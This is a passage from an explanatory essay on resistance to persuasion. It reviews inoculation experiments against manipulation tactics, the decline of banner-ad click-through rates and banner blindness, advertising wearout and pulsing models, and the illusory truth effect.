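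The first study had 1,583 British participants. Its videos covered polarization (stirring up one group against another), conspiracy theories and fake experts. The polarization video used the story of a pineapple-pizza lover caught in a shocking act to show how someone could use a rare case to turn people against everyone who likes pineapple on pizza.

The second study had 1,603 American participants, split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats, and covered three fallacies. Whataboutism answers an accusation by pointing to someone else's similar behaviour. Moving the goalposts means demanding a different kind of evidence once an argument has met the original demand. A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's argument. In the video, a politician wants to leave young skateboarders alone unless they commit a crime, and his rival accuses him of supporting old ladies being run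 over.

The table shows each video's effects compared with the control video, in standard deviations. A rise in the last column means viewers found honest posts more manipulative.

| Video | Discernment on its own tactic | Significant gains in discernment on other tactics | Significant rise in distrust of honest posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 0.20 | Fake experts, 0.22 | Conspiracy topics, 0.21 |
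| Conspiracy theories | 0.17, not significant | None | None |
| Fake experts | 0.02, not significant | None | Polarization topics, 0.28; conspiracy topics, 0.22 |
| Whataboutism | 0.16, not significant | Moving the goalposts, 0.25 | None |
| Moving the goalposts | 0.04, not significant | Whataboutism, 0.19 | Its own topics, 0.19 |
| Straw man | 0.23 | Whataboutism, 0.37; moving the goalposts, 0.23 | None |

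Only two of the six videos significantly improved discernment on the tactic they explained. Discernment also improved significantly in five of the 12 pairings of a video with a tactic it did not explain. The polarization video improved people's judgement of fake experts more than the video about fake experts did.

At face value, this pattern supports cross-protection, but it is odd because people who learn to recognise a particular technique should improve most on that one. It suggests that viewers learned something less specific, or that the tactics overlapped.

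Biddlestone and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves. A post can move the goalposts to set up a straw man, and a viewer might notice both techniques. Learning about straw men would then help with posts labelled "whataboutism" because some of those posts also misrepresented an opponent. An unfamiliar technique would share features with the training only by chance.

The other possibility is that a film about manipulation makes people more alert, whereas a film about freezer burn does not. Alertness can't explain all of the benefit, since the fake-experts video also dealt with deception and didn't improve discernment on anything. But no group watched a general warning about manipulation, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the particular lessons.

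Some of the apparent cross-protection was also plain distrust. Viewers of the polarization video rated conspiracy posts as more manipulative (0.27), but they also rated honest posts on those topics as more manipulative by a similar amount (0.21), and their discernment did not improve significantly. The fake-experts video made people more suspicious of honest posts on both topics it had not covered. These viewers resemble Ben from the earlier example.

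The goalposts video raised viewers' manipulativeness ratings for posts that moved the goalposts (0.23) and for honest posts on the same topics (0.19), so it barely changed their ability to tell the two apart. Its lesson may have been hard to follow. In the video, a game-show contestant argues that cows can't lay eggs, and her opponent objects that she has ignored a farmer who recently claimed to have seen one do it. Participants reported arguing back against this video much more than against the others.

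Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that some extra scepticism may do good because it can prompt people to check for manipulation, but they concede that distrust of reliable news might push people towards worse sources. Viewers could also reasonably have found some of the study's "honest" posts manipulative, such as one reporting that the oil company Exxon had known about the damage from fossil fuels in the 1950s and funded stories to distract from it.

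People rated the posts right after the video, when the lesson was freshest. The later 12-nation election study by Biddlestone and colleagues was much larger, but its reported gains were for posts that used the tactic in the video. It therefore provides evidence about new claims that use a taught tactic, while the two 2025 experiments remain the more direct evidence on untaught tactics.

### Are the techniques few and stable?

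The case for technique-based inoculation doesn't depend on people recognising wholly new tricks if there are hardly any. Roozenbeek and colleagues argue that misleading content constantly varies and changes, while the techniques behind it "largely remain the same". If that is true, a short course could cover most of the manipulation people will ever meet. Zhou and Shen likewise write of "broad-spectrum immunity" to misinformation.

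History offers some support. Kozyreva and colleagues compare a cigarette advertisement, which claimed that 20,679 physicians found Lucky Strikes less irritating, with the climate petition described earlier, whose 31,000 signatories were supposedly experts, though about 99 per cent had no expertise in climate science. The method was the same even though the subject was different, and other researchers have used the cigarette advertisement to prepare people for the petition.

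Lists of manipulation techniques vary in length. The game Bad News covers six. The vaccine game in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* covers four, including one that Bad News lacks, the naturalistic fallacy, which treats whatever is natural as good. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) uses a list of 23. Researchers compile such lists from manipulation that someone has already noticed, so the lists inevitably make manipulation look more familiar than it is.

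Common manipulation techniques are not necessarily effective. Bruns and colleagues ran a text classifier over 7,240 paragraphs about climate change and chose seven techniques found in both mainstream and misinforming media. They then showed 5,121 people in five European countries true and false claims about the climate, with and without these techniques. Only two techniques increased agreement with false claims. Appeals to authority raised it by about 0.17 points on a six-point scale, and the black-and-white fallacy, which falsely presents only two options, raised it by about 0.09 points. Name-calling reduced agreement with both true and false claims.

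Most of the seven techniques therefore did not work as exploits, at least in short statements about a subject on which many Europeans have already made up their minds. The versions with techniques were also longer, averaging 65 words against 42, which may have affected the ratings. Even so, training based on a list of common techniques could give people practice against tricks that have little effect and omit rarer ones that work.

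The techniques lowered agreement with true claims by about 0.15 points overall and had no clear effect on agreement with false ones, so people apparently already agreed less with some true statements because of their style.

Kozyreva and colleagues, by contrast, write that inoculation is ineffective against unexpected or novel deceptive techniques. They say educators should therefore prepare people for the most common and harmful techniques and update the lessons regularly. They cite no experiment for the claim that inoculation fails against new techniques, but they do recommend inoculation themselves.

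Their reasoning is based on how inoculation works. It trains people to spot what *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* calls "markers" of misinformation. A teacher can't show people the markers of a technique that nobody has identified. Updating the lessons helps only after someone has noticed the technique, explained it and taught the people at risk, and until then manipulators can use it unopposed. A manipulator who knows the lesson can also avoid the markers it teaches.

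A familiar technique can still deceive trained people if someone uses it well. Biddlestone and colleagues cite research by O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) suggesting that inoculation helps people detect new conspiracy theories only when the theories are implausible. If so, inoculated people may recognise clumsy examples like those in the lesson but miss the ones most likely to deceive them.

The two positions are partly about different things. "Appeal to emotion" is broad enough to cover almost any future message that frightens people, so new techniques will be rare at that level. But a person reading a message has to recognise the appeal in whatever form it takes, and the forms can be new every week. The disagreement is about whether people who have learned the broad category can recognise an unfamiliar example of it.

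Some defences could work against new tactics because they don't require people to recognise the tactic. In research that Kozyreva and colleagues review, professional fact-checkers judged websites better than history professors and students did because they quickly left an unfamiliar site to see what other sources said about it. After two 75-minute lessons on judging online sources this way, students were more than twice as likely to improve on a test as to do worse, while students without the lessons were equally likely to do either. Checking other sources takes time, though, and it fails when no independent source has covered the claim.

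### An experiment that would decide

The test has to include techniques that are both new and effective. Researchers could have writers or a computer program search for messages, rewarding those that change how untrained volunteers judge a fixed set of claims. Independent coders who didn't know the study's purpose would then compare the successful messages with published lists of techniques and discard any that used a known one. If almost no messages remained, that would be strong evidence that there are few effective techniques.

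New participants would be randomly assigned to four groups. The first would learn a standard list of techniques, the second would watch an equally engaging warning about manipulation that named no techniques, and the third would watch something unrelated. The fourth would learn about the new techniques, to show how much protection is possible. Everyone would then judge the surviving messages and honest messages on the same topics, and would do so again a month later.

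If people can apply what they learned to new techniques, those who learned the standard list should be better at telling new manipulative messages from honest ones than those who saw only the general warning. If Kozyreva and colleagues are right, the list should help only with the old techniques, and the two groups should do equally well on the new ones. If the trained group rejects more honest and manipulative messages alike, the lesson has only made them more suspicious.

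The study would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between them. Biddlestone and colleagues had about 400. Researchers should also repeat the search on people who have had the training, since a real manipulator would look for whatever still works on them.

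## Banner advertisements

Web users came to ignore banner advertisements without being trained to. A banner is a picture or strip of text on a web page that links to an advertiser's material. Publishers can count the clicks, so banners have left a longer record of people's responses than most exploits have. The usual measure is the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the banner appeared on a screen.

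### The first banners

HotWired, the online offshoot of *Wired* magazine, launched 14 banners on 27 October 1994, according to Guinness World Records' *First banner ad*. The best known was for the telephone company AT&T and read "Have you ever clicked your mouse right here? You will." It had no AT&T logo, and people who clicked it reached a page of links to museums.

Accounts of this banner usually give it a click-through rate of 44 per cent, a figure that comes from the memories of people who worked on it. In Digiday's *How the Banner Ad Was Born*, the founder of the advertising agency Modem Media gives 44 per cent as the initial rate. In *This Is The World's First Banner Ad* (2014), an oral history from the Internet History Podcast, his former colleague Joe McCambley recalls rates of around 80 per cent for two or three weeks, then a couple of months at about 44 per cent, a number he heard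 from AT&T's advertising manager. Andrew Anker, who ran HotWired, also recalls 70 to 80 per cent for many of the early banners but doubts that anyone remembers the exact figures.

The click-through rate was clearly very high, but the 44 per cent figure is a recollection about one campaign with a small audience, and the high rate did not last. Anker says that for the rest of 1994 and well into 1995, HotWired considered a banner bad if its rate was below 2 per cent. Williamson, in a survey published in 1996, put the site's average at 2.8 per cent.

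### Rebuilding the click-through series

Later figures cover many campaigns, but the companies that produced them counted different things. Jakob Nielsen, a website design consultant, gave click-through rates of 2 per cent for 1995, 0.5 per cent for October 1998 and 0.2 per cent for May 2000. Nielsen Media Research, an unrelated audience-measurement company, also found a fall from 2 to 0.5 per cent, according to Business News' *Banner ad appeal is fading rapidly* (1999).

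However, *Kids Click Banner Ads Most, Teens Least*, from InternetNews, gives a market average of 0.45 per cent for June 2000, as measured by Nielsen//NetRatings. People's willingness to click can hardly have doubled in a month. ClickZ's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* quotes an average of 0.22 per cent for "the top banners" from the same service, so the average may depend heavily on which banners are in the sample.

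DoubleClick, a company that delivered advertisements to websites, provides the best series of later figures. MediaPost published its quarterly averages for 2003 and 2004, and Google (2010), which by then owned DoubleClick, published the averages for 2008 and 2009. Even these figures are inconsistent, as Search Engine Journal's *Online advertising drew lower direct response rates in Q4* gives DoubleClick's rate as 0.4 per cent for what appears to be the last quarter of 2003, while MediaPost's table gives 0.54 per cent.

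| Period | Click-through rate | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1994 | 44% | Recollections of one campaign |
| 1995 | 2% | Market figure given by Jakob Nielsen |
| 1996 | 2.1% | Williamson's average |
| October 1998 | 0.5% | Market figure given by Jakob Nielsen |
| May 2000 | 0.2% | Market figure given by Jakob Nielsen |
| June 2000 | 0.45% | Market average from Nielsen//NetRatings |
| Early 2003 | 0.62% | DoubleClick's average |
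| Spring 2004 | 0.43% | DoubleClick's average |
| 2008 and 2009 | 0.10% | DoubleClick's average |

SiliconANGLE's *New Research* (2011) puts the rate at 0.09 per cent. Marketing websites often quote lower current figures, such as the 0.05 per cent in New Neuromarketing's *Don't bury traditional banner ads just yet*, which cannot be traced to any measurement.

Joining all these points into one curve would make the fall in click-through rates look steeper and smoother than the evidence supports. DoubleClick's figures alone give a half-life of about two years between 2004 and 2008, after which the rate stopped falling for at least a year. Jakob Nielsen's figures for 1995 to 1998 give a half-life of about 18 months.

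### How people miss a banner

Jan Benway of Rice University and D. M. Lane coined the term "banner blindness" in 1998. They asked people to find short facts on a website, such as a price or a telephone number. In their first experiment, a large, colourful banner led to some of these facts, and an ordinary text link led to others. People had significantly more trouble when they needed the banner.

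In the second experiment, 72 people searched while the researchers varied the banners' position, colour, animation and resemblance to advertisements. Afterwards, the researchers tested whether people recognised the banners that could have helped them. Of the 71 people who took this test, 55 did not recognise them.

Benway also found that people missed banners more often near the top of the page, far from the other links. In her thesis, *Banner blindness*, she reports that they even missed plain-text banners that looked nothing like advertisements. Animation didn't help people notice the banners. A bright background attracted people to a link only when it was in a list of other links.

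These results don't fit the idea that people had simply learned to avoid advertising. In *Banner Blindness, Human Cognition and Web Design* (1999), the psychologist Donald Norman proposes that people learn where web pages usually put links and look only there, just as they look for lost glasses on the floor or a cabinet but never on the ceiling. He calls this theory untested. If he is right, people resisted banners partly as a side effect of learning to use the web efficiently. Norman also suspects that people noticed the banners and scrolled past them.

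Whether people look at a banner depends on what they are doing. Simonetti and Bigne, in *Does banner advertising still capture attention?*, recorded the eye movements of 100 people on a page with three banners embedded in its content. Their two tasks were to read a news story and to find where to click next, and they disregarded the banners when reading the story.

Memory tests show a similar difference. In another experiment, 32 students spent 15 minutes on a university website that displayed 16 animated banners in turn. Half the students browsed freely and later recalled an average of one advertised company or product each. The other half had to use the site to answer a list of questions, and only about one in 16 of these students recalled any.

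A banner can also affect people who don't remember it. When researchers asked people to search for news headlines on a page with banners, the banners slowed the search even though people could not recall them afterwards. Recall was worst for animated banners. "Blindness" is therefore a partly misleading name, since a banner has to get some attention to slow a search.

### Missing what is useful

People who ignore everything that resembles an advertisement can miss information they need. Owens, Palmer and Chaparro (2014), in *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness*, measured this effect with 54 students and a travel website about Hawaii. The students had 105 seconds to find each piece of information, which was in the main text or in text advertisements at the top or side of the page.

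The students found 88 per cent of the answers in the main text, 56 per cent of those in the top advertisements and 37 per cent of those at the side. The gap may be partly due to the two practice tasks, which both had their answers in the main text and could have taught the students to look there. But the students were free to search the whole page and still missed most of the answers at the side.

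Owens and colleagues tested whether people avoid the look of an advertisement or its usual place by giving some students a version with the side advertisements on the left and the navigation menu on the right. These students missed the advertisements too, and they completed fewer tasks overall, 53.5 per cent against 67 per cent on the standard layout. They soon stopped looking for the menu in its old place, but only students with the standard layout got better at finding information in the advertisements during the session. Moving a banner to an unexpected place can therefore make a page harder to use without drawing more attention to the banner.

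### Why the clicks fell

Much of the first fall in click rates probably came from novelty wearing off. Otto Timmons, who helped make the AT&T banner, says people didn't know it was an advertisement. McCambley recalls early users clicking all over a page to find the links. Once people knew what a banner was, they had no reason to click out of curiosity, even if no advertiser had disappointed them.

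The audience changed as well. Early web users were mostly artists, technologists, academics and hackers, according to Digiday. Rick Boyce, who sold HotWired's advertising, guesses that most of the people clicking were in business and wanted ideas for their own sites. The general public might have clicked less even in 1994. Click rates also varied with age, in a way that experience doesn't easily explain. In the June 2000 figures, children clicked on 0.87 per cent of banners, nearly twice the average, while teenagers clicked on far fewer than average.

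People also saw many more advertisements. DoubleClick delivered 203.8 billion in the quarter that Search Engine Journal describes, 43 per cent more than a year earlier, while the click-through rate fell by 45 per cent. The company attributed the fall to the higher volume and to advertisers who cared more about promoting a brand than winning clicks. If total clicks had stayed the same, the extra advertisements would have cut the rate by 30 per cent. If both figures cover the same advertisements, total clicks also fell by about a fifth, so the higher volume could explain much of that year's decline but not all of it.

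Publishers can change the click-through rate by moving or resizing advertisements, even if their readers stay the same. Usability News cites a study in which advertisements a third of the way down the page got 77 per cent more clicks, and Google found that larger advertisements did better than small ones. Programs that load pages without clicking lower the rate, while those that click to collect money from advertisers raise it. Showing people the same banner repeatedly can also lower the rate.

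All of this happened at once, so the historical series can't show how much people learned. To isolate learning, researchers would have to show two randomly chosen groups different advertising for several months, then show both the same advertisements. If the groups then clicked at different rates, their earlier experience would have to be the cause.

Google has done this with the text advertisements on its search pages. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes the method. Google recognises a browser by its cookie, a small file stored on the user's device. One random group of cookies gets a changed system, such as one showing more advertisements, usually for about three months, while another group keeps the normal system. Both groups then get the same system, and the researchers compare how often users in each group click on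 the advertisements.

The researchers can make that comparison only after the treatment ends. To track learning during the treatment, they also give the changed system to a new random set of cookies each day, for that day only. These users see the same advertisements as the long-term group, but before that day they had almost always used the normal system.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the system. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, roughly along this curve:

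change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the learning rate. A single value of k fitted all ten cases reasonably well, so users took about the same time to reach half of the final change, whatever Google had altered.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that users became less willing to click after seeing or clicking poor advertisements and more willing after good ones. Advertisement quality included the quality of the page behind the link. This looks more like learning from bad experiences than like habituation, which would not depend on quality.

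The effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and for the business.

These experiments are good evidence that people learn whether advertisements are worth clicking. They don't show how much learning contributed to the fall in banner clicks, because they tested search advertisements, and did so long after most of the fall had happened. Facebook could test this more directly using an experiment it began in 2013, in which 0.5 per cent of its users see no advertisements. If it showed those users and everyone else the same advertisements for a few weeks, it could measure the effect of years of exposure, although novelty would probably increase clicks at first among the users who hadn't been seeing advertisements.

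### How advertisers responded

Nielsen (2007) describes banners that advertisers disguised as warnings from the user's computer, with messages such as "Your Internet Connection Is Not Optimized". Clicking the button to close the warning took people to the advertiser's site. These banners got many more clicks than ordinary ones, though some came from people trying to close them.

Native advertisements copy the appearance of the articles or posts around them. In-feed advertisements are native advertisements placed in a stream of posts. A Quartz article gives click-through rates of 1 per cent or more for native advertisements, compared with a fraction of a per cent for ordinary display advertisements. The article draws on research by Sharethrough, which sells native advertising, so the comparison needs caution. Native advertisements also appear where people are already reading, and Benway's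 results suggest that this placement would help even without the disguise.

HotWired's first visitors clicked on banners partly because they didn't recognise them as advertisements, and experienced users can make the same mistake with native advertisements. Publishers usually add a label, but people may not read it or know what it means. In interviews in 2003, Consumer Web Watch found that people tended to overlook the disclosures on paid search results. One person said it hadn't been clear that "sponsored" links were advertisements. These interviews concerned search engines, so they don't measure how many readers mistake a native advertisement for an article.

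Search advertisements have a more honest advantage, since they can offer something the person is already looking for. They brought in 47 per cent of internet advertising revenue in 2011, according to figures that Owens and colleagues cite. A Nielsen Norman Group eye-tracking study, described in ClickZ's *Internet Users Plagued by 'Banner Blindness'*, found that people read text advertisements more than graphical ones. But in later eye-tracking research, some people had learned to skip the advertisement at the top of Google's results, even though it looked little like a banner.

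Other advertisers tried to make their messages harder to ignore with animation and, later, video that plays automatically. This may add to the original problem. In the survey that SiliconANGLE describes, which two advertising companies commissioned, people said that banners distracted them from what they had come to see.

Users have also found ways to block advertisements from view. Prodigy, an online service that predated HotWired, put advertisements at the bottom of the screen, and Digiday reports that people could cover them with a strip of plastic fixed to the monitor. Users later blocked pop-up advertisements with software.

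### Influence without clicks

People can see a banner without clicking it and buy the product later. According to MediaPost, DoubleClick found that in the second quarter of 2004, people who had seen an advertisement without clicking it produced more than six times as many purchases and other "conversions" as people who had clicked. However, some of them would have bought the product anyway, and such a count can't separate them from the people the advertisement persuaded.

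*Over 16,000 Web Users Queried Across 12 Leading Sites*, from the Internet Advertising Bureau (IAB), describes a trial in which half the participants saw a test advertisement and half saw a control advertisement. A single showing raised awareness of the product and people's stated intention to buy it. However, the IAB represents companies that sell online advertising, and people who say they intend to buy a product may not do so.

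In a study of purchases, Jean-Pierre Dubé and his co-authors found that people who saw more banners were more likely to buy, even if they did not click at once (INFORMS, *O.R. Study Faults Reliance on Click-Through Rates to Assess Banner Ads*, 2002).

Clicks may also come from an unrepresentative minority. ClickZ's *The Ugly Truth About Click-Through Rate*, whose author worked for an advertising network, cites European research in which 84 per cent of web users never clicked on banners. The research also linked banners to more visits to advertisers' websites and more searches for their brands. If most customers never click, a fall in the click-through rate is weak evidence that banners no longer influence them.

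American spending on online advertising grew by 31.5 per cent between 2003 and 2004, to $9.6 billion, according to Poynter's *A Banner Decade*, while DoubleClick's click-through rates were falling. Spending doesn't prove that the advertisements worked, and the total includes search advertising. But banners might work even on people who ignore them. Lee and Ahn (2012) argue in *Attention to Banner Ads and Their Effectiveness* that people can process an advertisement unconsciously, and that it can change how they feel even if they don't remember it. Persuasion knowledge would then be little help, because someone who hasn't noticed an advertisement won't ask what the advertiser wants.

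## Repeated advertising messages

Web users can ignore a banner they have never seen before because they ignore banners in general. A television commercial or slogan, by contrast, reaches the same people many times. The tenth showing gives them no new evidence about the product, so if it still improves anyone's opinion of it, repetition is working as an exploit.

Repetition usually helps an advertisement at first. Marketing researchers call this early gain wear-in, and they call the loss of effect after further showings wearout. People's liking for an advertisement therefore often rises and then falls as they see it more times, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

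### Familiarity and tedium

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1970 that two opposing processes produce this curve. People are slightly wary of anything new and like it better as it becomes familiar, but repetition also bores them. Most of the benefit of familiarity comes early, while boredom builds up.

An example with invented numbers shows how familiarity and tedium together make liking peak and then fall. Suppose the first showing adds 10 points of liking through familiarity, and each later showing adds half as much as the one before. Tedium subtracts nothing at the first showing, 1 point at the second, 2 more at the third, 3 more at the fourth, and so on. Total liking after each of the first four showings is then 10, 14, 14.5 and 12.75 points, so it peaks at the third.

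| Showings | Total gain from familiarity | Total loss from tedium | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 1 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 3 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 6 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 10 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 15 | 4.7 |

The third showing adds 2.5 points and takes away 2, so it still helps. The fourth adds only 1.25 and takes away 3. If familiarity grew more slowly, with each showing adding four-fifths as much as the last, the peak would move to the fifth showing. This may be why complex advertisements can be repeated more. Cox and Cox (1988), in *What Does Familiarity Breed?*, found that people's opinions of complex advertisements improved with exposure, while their opinions of simple ones did not.

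Cacioppo and Petty (1979), in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, looked for the two processes in listeners' thoughts. In two experiments, participants heard a persuasive message one, three or five times in a row and said how much they agreed with it. Agreement rose and then fell as repetitions increased, whichever position the message took.

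In the second experiment, participants also listed their thoughts. As the message was repeated, counterarguments became less common and then more common, the reverse of the pattern for agreement, while irrelevant thoughts kept increasing. The number of arguments people recalled was unrelated to how much they agreed with the message. FIU's *Repeated Messages*, a university summary of the study, explains that a few repetitions give listeners time to see the merits of the arguments, but that with more, they get bored or resent being pressed, and so attack the message or think about something else.

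This kind of wearout involves more than habituation, because listeners think up objections as well as responding less. The experiments tested only three levels of repetition, so they could not show whether the peak came at two, three or four hearings.

### How many showings are too many?

*Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) pooled earlier experiments and found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and had not levelled off by the eighth exposure. An advertiser who wants people to remember a name could therefore choose a different amount of repetition from one who wants people to like it.

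The figure of ten is an average from experiments, in which researchers generally show people the advertisement. It is well above the peak in agreement that Cacioppo and Petty found at about three hearings. Their participants heard a whole argument several times in succession, which probably became tedious faster than a short commercial would. According to New Neuromarketing's *Want to get your brand 'on top of mind'?*, a marketing site's summary of the meta-analysis, repetition improved attitudes more when the exposures were spaced out and people were not very involved with the product.

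Brand familiarity also changes the effect of repetition. *Brand Familiarity and Advertising Repetition Effects* (Campbell and Keller, 2003) reports two experiments with television and internet advertisements, in which the same advertising was attributed to either a familiar or an unfamiliar brand. Repetition made the advertising less effective for the unfamiliar brand, while wearout came later for the familiar one. Since the advertising was the same, boredom with its pictures and words can't be the whole explanation. People may ask sooner why an unknown company keeps advertising to them, which would be a use of persuasion knowledge. They may also have more to think about when they see a brand they know.

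Heavy repetition can also reduce recall of a brand name, apparently because people stop paying attention to the advertisements rather than because they lose the memory. *Advertising wearout* (Craig, 1976) describes two experiments. In the first, very heavy repetition of print advertisements reduced brand-name recall. The second controlled for inattention and for irritation at the repetition, and the wearout disappeared. Recall after the highest level of repetition then lasted at least as well as recall after lower levels.

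Tellis (1997), in *Effective Frequency*, argued against any universal rule for how often to repeat an ad, whether the rule favors very few exposures or constant repetition, and later experiments give little reason to disagree.

### Wearout outside the laboratory

Records from websites cover far more people than experiments do. Aharon, Kaplan and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Frequency Capping for Improved Ad Click Prediction in Yahoo Gemini Native*, analysed 30 days of native advertisements, shown many billions of times on Yahoo's sites and its partners' sites. When users had already seen a campaign once, their click-through rate was 20 per cent lower than for a campaign new to them. After seven earlier views it was almost 50 per cent lower, which, taken literally, gives the click-through rate a half-life of a little over seven views.

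Men and women showed nearly the same pattern, but after five views, the drop for people in their fifties was more than twice the drop for people in their twenties. Aharon and colleagues suggest that younger users are more accustomed to online advertising.

The people who see a campaign eight times differ from those who see it once, so these figures don't show that each person's interest halved. Suppose that light users of a site click on 1 per cent of advertisements and heavy users on 0.5 per cent, however often they see them. If first showings are split evenly between the two groups, the average click rate for those showings is 0.75 per cent. If only heavy users stay long enough for an eighth showing, the rate for that showing is 0.5 per cent, which is a third lower even though nobody has lost interest.

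Yahoo's own system could have biased the figures in the other direction. When Aharon and colleagues collected them, the system was already penalizing advertisements a user had seen before, so a much-repeated advertisement could keep appearing only if it was unusually promising in other ways.

Lewis (2010), in *Measuring the effects of online advertising on human behavior*, used a natural experiment on Yahoo's front page to address the selection problem. Some of the variation in how often people saw a campaign there did not depend on the people themselves. Some campaigns lost effect after one or two views, while others still gained as much from each additional view after 50 as at the start. Many campaigns that seemed to wear out in a simple analysis showed little or no wearout once Lewis accounted for who was seeing the ads.

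The Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, likewise concludes in a review that true wearout is less common than advertisers once assumed and occurs mainly when an advertisement is poor or runs very often in a short time. Its members have some interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with Lewis's more careful analysis. The 50 per cent fall at Yahoo is best read as an association and is probably not the rate at which a typical person tires of a typical campaign.

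Advertising systems can respond to wearout even when its cause is unknown. By default, Yahoo had shown a user the same campaign at most five times a week and the same advertisement at most twice a day. Aharon and colleagues replaced these limits with a program that learned from past clicks how far to lower an advertisement's score after each view. An advertisement that a user had probably tired of then tended to lose its place to one the user was more likely to click. In a live test on part of Yahoo's traffic, the program raised revenue per thousand showings by 7.3 per cent.

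### Recovery during a pause

Many companies advertise in bursts, a practice called pulsing. Theorists long could not justify it because their models nearly always favoured even spending. Naik, Mantrala and Sawyer (1998), in *Planning Media Schedules in the Presence of Dynamic Advertising Quality*, offered an explanation based on wearout and recovery.

They started from a model that the economists Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow published in 1962. As Huang, Leng and Liang (2012) set it out in *Recent Developments in Dynamic Advertising Research*, a company has a stock of goodwill, A, which grows with its spending on advertising, u, and fades at a constant rate, here called f:

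dA/dt = u − fA

In this model, a pound spent in January adds as much goodwill as a pound spent in June, and that goodwill fades at the same rate. The timing of the spending therefore doesn't affect the total goodwill it produces over the years.

Naik and colleagues applied the model to people's awareness of a brand and let the quality of the advertisement, q, change over time. Quality here means how effective the advertisement currently is. It declines with the mere passage of time, which they call copy wearout, and with heavy exposure, which they call repetition wearout. When the advertising stops, people forget the details, and the advertisement seems fresher when it comes back. A simplified version of these ideas in symbols is:

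dA/dt = qu − fA

while the advertisement runs: dq/dt = −(c + wu)q

during a pause: dq/dt = −cq + r(1 − q)

The constants c and w set the speed of copy and repetition wearout, and r sets the speed of recovery. A fresh advertisement has a quality of 1. The term (1 − q) is the quality it has lost, so a badly worn advertisement recovers quickly at first and then more slowly.

Suppose a company has 12 units of money to spend on an advertisement over 12 weeks. Each week the advertisement loses 2 per cent of its quality through age, plus 10 per cent for every unit spent. In a week off, it regains 30 per cent of what it has lost. The company can spend one unit every week, or it can spend two units a week for two weeks, stop for two weeks, and repeat this cycle until the 12 weeks are over.

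| Schedule | Quality at the start of the last week of advertising | Total effective advertising (quality × spending) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit every week | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| Bursts of two weeks on, two weeks off | 0.57 | 8.9 |
| The same bursts, if quality never recovered | 0.27 | 6.9 |

The bursts yield about 37 per cent more from the same budget, almost entirely because quality recovers during the pauses. In the first pause, for example, it rises from 0.61 to 0.79. Mesak had reached a similar conclusion about pulsing for established products that people buy often in *An Aggregate Advertising Pulsing Model with Wearout Effects* (1992).

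Naik and colleagues tested their model on awareness surveys and spending records for a major cereal brand and a brand of milk chocolate. It fitted both sets of data well, and the best schedules it produced for each brand were pulsed. But it did not fit decisively better than the Nerlove–Arrow model, which omits wearout, so the data were consistent with wearout and recovery but not strong evidence for them. The estimated gains from better schedules also came from the model, since neither company had tried those schedules.

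The case for pulsing also rests on an assumption that quality recovers only when the advertising stops. Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, make a different assumption, in which each showing leaves behind a penalty that starts to shrink at once:

value of showing i = B(i) − γ × the sum of δ^(tᵢ − tⱼ) over all earlier showings j

B(i) is the benefit of the i-th showing before any penalty, γ is the strength of the penalty, and tᵢ − tⱼ is the time since an earlier showing. The number δ, between 0 and 1, determines how long the penalty lasts. If δ is 0.7, half of the penalty is gone after about two units of time, and if δ is 0.99, this takes about 69 units. Darmasubramanian and colleagues cite estimates across that whole range, which is too wide for an advertiser to work out how long a pause should be.

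When the penalty fades quickly, the best schedule in their model is almost even. When it fades slowly, the best schedule puts several showings at the very beginning and very end of the period and spaces the rest evenly between them. A showing in the middle is closer in time to the others than one at either end, so it incurs larger penalties. They derived these results from mathematics and simulation and did not test the schedules on people.

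In both models, a worn-out message can work again after a rest, as we would expect if habituation is part of wearout. Gaps between showings also help people remember. Janiszewski, Noel and Sawyer (2003) analysed 97 studies of verbal learning, and most of the findings fitted explanations in which a second exposure strengthens memory more when people have to retrieve or reconstruct their memory of the first.

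### Changing the message

Advertisers can introduce a new version of an advertisement instead of waiting for people to forget. In the invented example above, the net effect has fallen to 4.7 after six showings. If a new version kept the familiarity of the brand but removed all the tedium, the seventh showing would raise the effect to nearly 20, higher than the original peak. This is the most favourable case, since some boredom would probably carry over to a similar advertisement and a very different one would lose some of the familiarity.

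Direct evidence for this restart is limited. *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection* (2019) describes laboratory experiments, published by Chatterjee and colleagues in 2003, in which some people saw the same advertisement repeatedly and others saw varied ones. The varied advertisements got a higher click-through rate, but the samples were small and the difference was not statistically significant. The 2019 paper also mentions an experiment in which high-quality advertisements did not wear out, so variation may help weak advertisements most.

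Advertisers routinely replace their material. *Ad Creative Discontinuation Prediction with Multi-Modal Multi-Task Neural Survival Networks* (2022) describes wearout in digital advertising as inevitable, and explains that staff try to judge from experience when a long-running advertisement is about to fail so that they can have another ready. Advertisers also make many versions at the start and soon drop most of them. When the audience tires of one version, the advertiser pays to make another, which may not cost much.

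### When repetition makes a claim seem truer

People can also come to believe a statement because they have heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer. One such statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. People apparently don't always consult what they know when a statement feels familiar.

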